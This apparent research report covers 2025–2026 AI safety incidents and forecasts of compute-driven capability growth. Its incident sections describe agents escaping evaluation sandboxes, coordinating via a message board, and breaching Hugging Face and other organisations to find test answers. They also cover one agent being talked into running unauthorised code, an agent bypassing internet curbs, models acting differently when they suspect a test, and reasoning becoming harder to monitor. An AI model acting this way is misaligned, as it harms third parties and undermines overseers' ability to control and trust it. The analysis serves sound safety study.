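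Staffing and funding figures give only a rough idea of how much effort goes into safety. The research firm Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of their more than 11,000 employees, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimate was too low but declined to give their own. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to a £27 million fund for outside alignment research, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in the same year.

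Zuckerberg argues that companies already have good reason to invest in alignment, because people won't use agents that act against their wishes. His argument is plausible for failures that users notice, such as an agent ignoring instructions, but less convincing for failures that are rare, hidden, or mainly harm people other than the user.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that if automated AI research becomes dangerous enough, governments should encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest work to work that makes further automation safer. To enforce this, officials would need to define clearly what counts as compute spent on safety. Training a model to be honest, for example, makes it both safer and more useful, so a company could meet a target partly by relabelling work it already does.

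## Safety problems seen in tested and deployed systems in 2025 and 2026

Between July 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic judged that their models had crossed several of the capability thresholds in the companies' own policies. In the same period, some of those models broke into other organisations' computers without permission during tests. These cases are closer to real use than controlled experiments are, but their causes are harder to separate because the models, the number of agents and the safeguards all varied at once.

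### Which thresholds models have crossed

OpenAI's policy has a High and a Critical level for dangerous abilities. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can write working remote attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

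Anthropic has separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers new ones.

| Date | Model | Company's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | High in biology |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | High in cybersecurity |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), before release | Critical in cybersecurity not ruled out |
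| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity |
| 5 November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | Critical in cybersecurity |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not reached |

The early entries were precautions. OpenAI had no firm proof that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The evidence for the Critical level is stronger. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. In later tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for vetted customers, helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the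 Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

The biology verdict is harder to check. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the CB-2 threshold but complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear what result would have met it. Graders estimated that expert teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists a revised threshold for new weapons, so verdicts from before and after August may not refer to the same threshold.

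Larger training runs probably contributed to these crossings, but we can't tell how much without figures for each model's training compute. The effect of inference compute is clearer. In a Lyptus Research study of AI models' time horizons on hacking tasks, reported by The Decoder, GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its token limit was raised from two million to ten million. Horizons in the study have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the same gain from newer models would take about ten months.

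### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit flawed software to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Some escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an internal research model comparable in scale to its released model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face's own investigation supports the view that the agents were looking for test answers and weren't trying to do damage.

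The behaviour began during training. On 12 May an agent left a note in a shared software store asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later an agent gained internet access that OpenAI hadn't intended. An internal team noticed both problems in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know about the agents' message board in the store or how significant it was. Staff rebuilt the store and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new board. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, 68 days after the first note and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

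Fortune notes that METR and Redwood Research investigated the breach independently, but that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. Outsiders therefore depend largely on OpenAI for information about May and June. Its account of the missed warnings is fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent its own mistakes, but its claims about how well its safeguards would have worked deserve more caution.

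### Capability, numbers and mistakes

A much weaker model probably couldn't have done this, because the agents had to find and combine several unknown flaws. But the model didn't need to be unusually large. GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private test data. The research model's training seems to have mattered more than its size. During one of its reinforcement learning runs, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training rewarded them for it. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common, which OpenAI thinks came from training models to work in teams.

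The number of agents mattered too. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. If each agent had a 0.1% chance of finding a way out, a single agent would almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of 1,200 would succeed is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. A message board makes one agent's discovery available to all the others.

The agents also changed each other's behaviour. One reasoned that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then ran it after another agent posted a message telling it to. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

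OpenAI did not need all the compute it had in 2026 to run 1,200 agents. In October 2025, it already had enough inference compute for tens of millions of digital workers on a narrow set of tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The breach could therefore have happened without the growth in installed compute, though that growth allows companies to run many more such tests at once. Compute per agent mattered more directly, because the agents that drove the incident reasoned at extreme length, and some took greater risks as they reasoned for longer.

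The test encouraged this behavior. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. Many agents already had the hidden answer but kept going because they wrongly believed that the grader also checked how they had found it. Better instructions about when to stop might have prevented much of this.

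Proper safeguards might have prevented nearly all of it. OpenAI ran these tests without the protections it uses for customers. When it added ChatGPT's standard software and instructions in a later experiment, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, although it had improved them knowing what to look for.

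A hundredfold reduction would still have left about seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack, and one successful agent could have shared its method with others. The lack of safeguards was probably the easiest cause to fix, but as the number of agents grows, safeguards have to become more reliable to give the same protection.

### Breaches at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

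Correctly configured tests would presumably have kept the models away from real targets. A weaker model with the same access might have attempted the same attacks and failed. The number of agents is a less convincing explanation here than at OpenAI, because a single capable agent with access to a real target could be enough.

Another mistake at Anthropic involved no breach. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were off for 11 months. This could have happened with any model, but it matters only if the model knows something dangerous. Human error was the immediate cause in both Anthropic cases, but the same error is more dangerous with a more capable model.

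### Do newer models break out less often?

In the companies' own tests, the newest models mostly fail less often than older ones, which suggests that capability alone does not cause these failures. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. OpenAI used honeypots, tempting targets that testers plant to see whether a model will attack them. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* gives the results for OpenAI's specialised hacking models.

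The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a less reassuring result when it tested Astra before release. The test ran with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, in a simulation where the model could attack targets outside its task. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports how often Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested.

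| Behaviour in the test | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Used files or credentials outside the sandbox (Anthropic) | Mythos 5: 39% | Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |
| Went for a honeypot during very hard hacking tasks (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 56% | Astra: 0% |
| Left the permitted bounds in a honeypot test (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Cyber: 5.51% | GPT-6 Cyber: 0.07% |
| Completed an unrequested attack in a simulation (AISI) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3% | Astra: 29.2% |

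The results for Astra can both be right. OpenAI counted attempts, while AISI counted completed attacks, which depend on skill as well as willingness. GPT-5.6 Sol may have attempted attacks more than 6.3% of the time but failed at some of them. The tests also used different situations, and a model that has learned to leave one kind of target alone may still attack another. OpenAI designed its honeypot test around the Hugging Face incident, so good results on it are weak evidence of how a model will behave in new situations.

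The large falls show that developers can improve a model's behaviour while its abilities grow. OpenAI credits changes in pretraining and more careful grading during reinforcement learning. GPT-6 Cyber left its permitted bounds about 79 times less often than GPT-5.6 Cyber, but the number of agents is also growing. At the latest rate, the world's capacity to run agents grows by a factor of 4.6 a year. If that rate continued and companies used all the added capacity to run more copies, the total number of violations would return to its old level in just under three years.

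### Models that suspect a test

Good test results are less informative if models behave differently when they think someone is testing them. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The low rate of sandbox escapes could therefore partly reflect caution during tests.

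It's unclear whether greater capability made models more likely to suspect they were being tested, since experiments on open models have given conflicting results on whether awareness of tests grows with size. The number of agents seems irrelevant here. More realistic tests might help, and so might records of ordinary use, though dangerous behaviour could be too rare to appear in those records. Anthropic acknowledges in its own risk assessment that models may be aware of tests more often than it believes, and that their behaviour may change suddenly with scale.

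Developers can also look for dangerous plans in a model's written reasoning. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for training and tests with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. But it has reported that Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor. This may be because monitors have less to read, since OpenAI found that Astra needed far fewer tokens than Sol to write exploits. If a model never writes down its plan, giving monitors more compute can't recover the plan from its written reasoning, and they would have to rely on the model's actions and internal activity.

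### How a danger spreads

A company can restrict its own model, but other developers will usually match it later. Some of them release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, up from around three months in October 2025.

After such a release, the developer can't withdraw the model or stop users from removing its safeguards. AISI therefore treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses.

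Open-weight models seem to lag further behind in cybersecurity than they do overall. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months. AISI had earlier estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

Part of the explanation may be that the benchmarks in Epoch AI's cyber index mostly test whether a model can build exploits, and open models are worse at this than at finding flaws. For example, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%. But it completed 130 attack tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247. These are Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. US government testers at CAISI also judged the previous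 version, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, one could match Astra's cyber abilities in March or April 2027. That date is rough because a model could match a score on an index without reaching OpenAI's Critical level. Developers might also hold back their most dangerous models. Z.ai initially gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

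Falling prices make dangerous AI capabilities available to more people. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If that continues, an attack that needs $10,000 of inference would cost $1,000 to $2,000 a year later and $100 to $400 after two years. In August 2025, Epoch AI also reported that the performance of the best models becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. People who run a model on their own hardware avoid the provider's monitoring.

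Attackers can also make up for an older model by using more compute. If open models benefit from extra tokens as GPT-5.3-Codex did, using about two and a half times as many tokens would double the length of the hacking tasks they can complete, which would offset a lag of almost six months. This estimate is extrapolated from two measurements of one model, so the exact figure is unreliable.

Epoch AI's researchers estimate that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while supply grows three- to fourfold. The chip shortage should keep large attacks expensive for longer, but it would do little to stop small ones.

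### How much harm has followed

AI models have already caused or contributed to some harm. Hugging Face lost limited private data, and Axios reports findings by researchers at the security company Dream that attackers used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. This shows a risk of misuse, but not that anyone made a weapon.

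After the launch of Claude Fable 5, the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident did not detectably increase, according to surveys by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos in June and September 2026. This is evidence against the idea that stronger models immediately cause widespread harm.

The polls could easily miss a small increase, though. If each had about 2,000 respondents, like the October survey in Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), and 10% reported an incident, a rise of less than two percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Surveys of individuals also miss most attacks on companies and governments, and three months may be too short for criminals to change their methods.

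Defenders may also have limited harm by using the same abilities. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla has begun to fix. A Mozilla engineer who worked with successive Claude models told Anthropic that each round left fewer and subtler bugs. This approach works best when defenders get a model first and users install the fixes before attackers catch up.

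*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) provides older evidence on biology. In its randomised trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models and others with only the internet. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis of the pooled results suggested that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.7 to 2.6.

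The trial shows that beginners don't automatically gain practical laboratory skill from using a knowledgeable model. But the participants used mid-2025 models, and a similar trial with 2026 models could turn out differently. The teams in Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2 were experts who already had the practical skills the novices lacked. A more capable model may therefore help trained scientists well before it helps beginners. That would limit how many people could misuse it, but not how much harm each could do.

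## How the pace of compute changes when capabilities and dangers arrive

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do in a few years often just extend METR's trend in time horizons. But compute also grew exponentially over the same period, and if its growth slows, growth in time horizons may slow too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a simple model to estimate by how much.

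### From compute to time horizons

The model has two equations:

- Y = F(A × C)
- dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, Y is an AI model's 50% time horizon, C is its training compute, A is the efficiency of its algorithms, and F is whatever function turns effective compute, A × C, into a time horizon. The second equation gives how fast algorithms improve. E is the compute researchers use for experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve.

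Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. If E grows steadily, this rate settles at the level where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The growth rate of A is then λ/β times that of E. If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate g, the time horizon grows as follows:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

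Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. The horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon does too.

This works only if γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it has stayed constant, because horizons and OpenAI's research and development compute both grew at steady rates up to 2025. They estimate γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, ten times the compute for both training and experiments makes the horizon 7.7 times longer, compared with only 2.8 times longer if training compute grows tenfold and algorithms don't change.

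To check whether γ is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Algorithms barely differ within a family, so if γ is constant, plotting horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. A single slope fitted well, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Meta had trained its large and small models on the same text, which put the large ones at a disadvantage. Adjusting for this with the Chinchilla formula raised the R² to 0.949.

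The evidence is limited to two families, most of the horizons are inferred from other benchmarks, and the lines flatten slightly at the top. The test also covers only the first equation, so it would have given the same result if algorithmic progress depended entirely on researchers' ideas rather than on compute.

### The forecast and the record since

Whitfill and colleagues combined the model with OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. If compute kept growing at its old rate, AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2029. With the slowdown, it would reach that level in 2033. The slowdown would delay 80% reliability on these tasks by seven years.

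Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If horizons grow a third as fast after 2028, a milestone that would otherwise arrive six months into the slowdown takes 18 months, and one that would arrive after three years takes nine years. The delays would also be longer if γ falls as compute grows, and the flattening lines are weak evidence that it does. One-week tasks would then arrive seven years late instead of two.

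Time horizons have since grown faster than the model implied. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months, the best AI system in February 2026 would have reached about 4 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and even the low end of the estimate's wide range was 5 hours. OpenAI's compute was still growing about fourfold a year, so a faster build-out doesn't explain the difference.

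A likely reason is that the model leaves out inference compute, and recent systems gained a lot from longer reasoning. That could be a one-time gain, after which horizons would follow compute again. Even so, 2033 now looks too late for one-month tasks at 50% reliability, unless there is an early and severe slowdown. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings from 12 hours. At the old pace of seven months per doubling, models would reach that length in spring 2028, or in early 2029 if Opus 4.6's true horizon was only 5 hours.

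The model's main prediction, that slower compute growth means slower progress, remains untested because spending hasn't slowed. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026. Any effect may also take time to appear. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected that if compute growth dropped sharply by 2029, progress wouldn't be obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032. Developers need time to learn to use their newest systems, and could get more out of the chips they already had.

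### Faster software without more chips

The main objection to the model is that AI could speed up software research by itself. Eth and Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that once AI automates AI research, each improvement could speed up the next without any new hardware. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility because they assume in their second equation that only compute drives research.

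Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the same equation but let E stand for research labour done by AI. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Better algorithms let a company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, so they assume that E grows in proportion to A. The equation becomes:

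dA/dt ∝ A^(1 + λ − β)

Progress now accelerates if λ is greater than β, meaning that extra research labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Chan and colleagues use 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which are averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

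The estimates are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% range for λ/β includes values below 1, which would mean that progress gradually slows. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which matters most in the case they are studying, where the number of chips is fixed.

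If AI became as good as expert researchers at today's running costs, a shortage of compute for experiments would probably limit research more than a shortage of AI labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily tokens would match a day's work by 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

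### Whether research labour can replace compute

Tom Davidson examines this problem in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He uses a standard economic formula for combining two inputs:

S = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

S is the speed of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, all set to 1 today. The value of ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, S can't exceed (½)^(1/ρ), however much labour a company adds.

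| ρ | Maximum speed of progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | no limit |

Epoch AI cited an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to −0.4. Davidson thinks factories are a poor guide. Economists' estimates usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while automated research could increase labour by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. AI researchers could also design smaller experiments, stop bad ones early, or look for improvements that need few experiments.

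A sceptic can answer that some ideas work only at large scale, so researchers have to test them in runs close to the size of the biggest models. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the world has had enough compute for fewer and fewer such tests over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence that the need for large tests doesn't strictly limit progress at today's pace, but weaker evidence about research at 30 times that pace, when companies would have to learn far more from each unit of compute.

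Davidson's best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0, partly because he judges that lower values give implausibly low maximum speeds. He puts the chance of a software explosion at 10% to 40%, which he defines as a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year on existing hardware. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, gives about a 60% chance of an explosion that fits more than three years of recent progress into less than one year. This is a lower threshold, since three years of progress is about a 3,400-fold rise if compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year.

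Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the relationship between compute and labor at four AI companies from 2014 to 2024, a period when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to such a change by shifting their spending towards compute, the two inputs are substitutes. The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for inputs that easily replace each other and below 1 for those that don't.

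The first estimate used raw compute and gave an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, which implies that labour could easily replace chips. The second used the number of experiments a company could afford to run at close to the size of the largest models. It gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that labour can't replace such experiments at all.

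The data can't show which version is right. They include only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. In the second version, this assumption puts research compute on both sides of the equation, so the close fit means little. It also conflicts with Epoch AI's later estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

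Newer theoretical work hasn't settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can replace human researchers but leaves shortages of training and experimental compute to future research. Companies could learn more by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and compute, though this would be expensive.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

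Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without more people or chips. In their model, this happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows;
- how much a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) adds to research effort;
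- how many ECI points better algorithms add.

They set the first number at 1 because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about threefold a year. They set the third at 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold rise in effective compute, so the second must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released when AI had little clear effect on engineers' speed. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, so the true gain per point would be even smaller.

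But the recent gain could be higher than the average. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight had brought all of it, the recent gain would be 19% per point, above the threshold. That assumes a fourfold productivity gain; with a twofold gain, it would be 9%. The threshold is also uncertain. It is based on a gain of 6.5 points per 2.7-fold rise in compute, or 15 points per tenfold rise, but the two largest Llama 3.1 models differed by only 5 points per tenfold rise. At that rate, the threshold would be 46%.

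In a 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR later found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, mostly through its own use of AI, which makes such an acceleration more plausible. The finding doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because Anthropic's compute was still growing.

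The acceleration could also be short-lived. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. If agents improve only some parts of AI development, the others eventually limit progress. For example, code that already uses chips at 50% of their peak speed can become at most twice as fast. Agents might also get much better at research with measurable results while improving little at other work.

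Compute growth still looks like a major influence on when capabilities and dangers arrive, but no longer the only one that matters. If AI keeps getting better at research, forecasts based only on chips probably underestimate the pace of progress.

### Risk by year

An example shows why the pace of compute growth might affect risk. Suppose a dangerous ability will appear somewhere in the next five orders of magnitude of training compute, with every point on that logarithmic scale equally likely. The table uses the growth rates from *Slowdown After 2028* for the periods before and after budgets stop rising.

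| Growth per year | Orders of magnitude covered per year | Chance that the ability appears in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.55 times | 0.55 | 11% |
| 1.4 times | 0.15 | 3% |

The slowdown cuts the yearly risk almost fourfold by spreading the five orders of magnitude over 34 years instead of nine. Developers still cover all five eventually, so the total risk falls only if people use the extra time to prepare.

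The calculation counts only physical training compute. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year even as compute growth slows, effective compute rises by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year before the slowdown and 0.62 after it, so the risk falls by only 40%. The risk falls fourfold only if algorithmic progress slows as much as compute growth, which Whitfill and colleagues assume and Davidson disputes.

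Dangerous levels may also cluster around the point where AI can do most research without people. If so, a slowdown that started just before that point would help much more than one that started just after it. Slower training doesn't reduce the danger from existing models, which people can still run in larger numbers, for longer, or with better tools.

### Growth, slowdown or pause

The table shows how much the compute of the largest training run would grow between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030 at each of the same two growth rates.

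| Path | Increase by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Growth continues | 159 times |
| Growth slows at the end of 2028 | 25 times |
| Two-year pause, then growth resumes from the old level | 13 times |
| Two-year pause, then developers catch up using chips bought meanwhile | 159 times |

The safest path depends on what the remedies need. If protection against a new danger takes three years of ordinary work, such as repairing old software or passing laws, training compute would grow 45-fold in that time at the current pace but less than threefold after a slowdown, so a slowdown would leave models changing much less while people prepared. Chan and colleagues give the example of vaccines, which people must manufacture and distribute, while a virus spreads by itself.

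If the remedy itself needs larger models, however, slower growth in compute would lengthen the dangerous period, unless developers could keep the dangerous model out of use or find a remedy that needs less compute. A remedy that takes ten times as much compute as the dangerous model would arrive about 17 months later if compute grew fivefold a year, but almost seven years later if it grew 1.4-fold a year.

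Most of the known remedies seem to depend more on time than on larger models. Anthropic's experiments with automated safety research, for example, ran on single chips and depended mainly on good tests. Continued growth in computing power therefore looks like the riskiest path for dangers that are already visible. The case for it is stronger if future models prove much better at finding remedies than at creating new dangers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. If so, developers would need the remedies before they had the strongest models.

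Unlike a deliberate pause, a slowdown caused by a lack of money would affect nearly all developers without needing an agreement, but nobody could choose when it started. Companies short of money might also cut safety work first.

### Compute overhang

Opponents of a pause argue that it could make later progress more sudden. Suppose governments capped the size of training runs for two years while companies kept buying chips and testing new methods. At recent rates, chip sales would grow about sixfold and algorithms would become nine times as efficient. When the cap ended, developers could immediately train with six times the compute.

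The jump could be larger than that. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale. In their extreme example, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If both start at 1 and A rises to 9 while compute is capped, capability stays at 1. When the cap ends and T rises to 6, capability jumps to 36. If capability were simply A × T, it would rise ninefold during the cap and only sixfold afterwards.

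One reply is that chips wouldn't keep accumulating at the same rate during a pause. Investors pay for them because they expect better models, so orders would fall if they believed the pause would hold. A pause could also cover chip purchases or the construction of data centres. But companies might still buy chips to serve customers, and could later use them for training.

Governments could also control how a pause ends. Chan and colleagues suggest limits on how much capabilities may rise in a given period, and ways to check that companies comply. A gradual restart would remove much of the overhang problem, provided governments could enforce the limits on every major developer.

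Even a sudden catch-up only brings developers to where they would have been without the pause. The choice is between steady growth with no extra preparation and a jump after two years of extra preparation. The overhang argument is strong against a pause that nobody uses to prepare, but weaker against one with a clear programme of safety work and a controlled restart.

A company that paused alone for a year would probably lose its lead, because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Stopping only the growth of compute might also take effect slowly. The same commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed, with low confidence, that if companies froze both compute and hiring, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall by half.

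### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

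In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It still launched GPT-6 Cyber for vetted customers in early November.

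These pauses gave staff time to fix known security problems, but the short ones hardly affected the pace of compute. At 3.55-fold annual growth, the compute of the largest training system increases by only about 5% in two weeks. The pauses also covered only particular kinds of work at one company, so chip orders and competitors' training could continue. They show that companies can stop risky work quickly, but they don't show that the industry can slow down together.

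In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an extra year or two. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. The other steps depend on competitors and governments.

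An extra year or two could matter a great deal in cybersecurity. If models' hacking horizons keep doubling every 5.7 months, the horizons defenders face at a given date would be about four times shorter with a one-year delay and about 19 times shorter with a two-year delay. But METR's November report on Anthropic gives no sign that the call alone slowed progress.

### Laws that count training compute

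Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting the compute used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

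A training-compute threshold is convenient because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before the model exists, when nobody can yet test what it will do. The threshold also exempts most small companies. But it doesn't count inference compute, so a model can gain dangerous abilities after training without moving closer to the threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking horizon more than tripled when testers let it use five times as many tokens, with no extra training.

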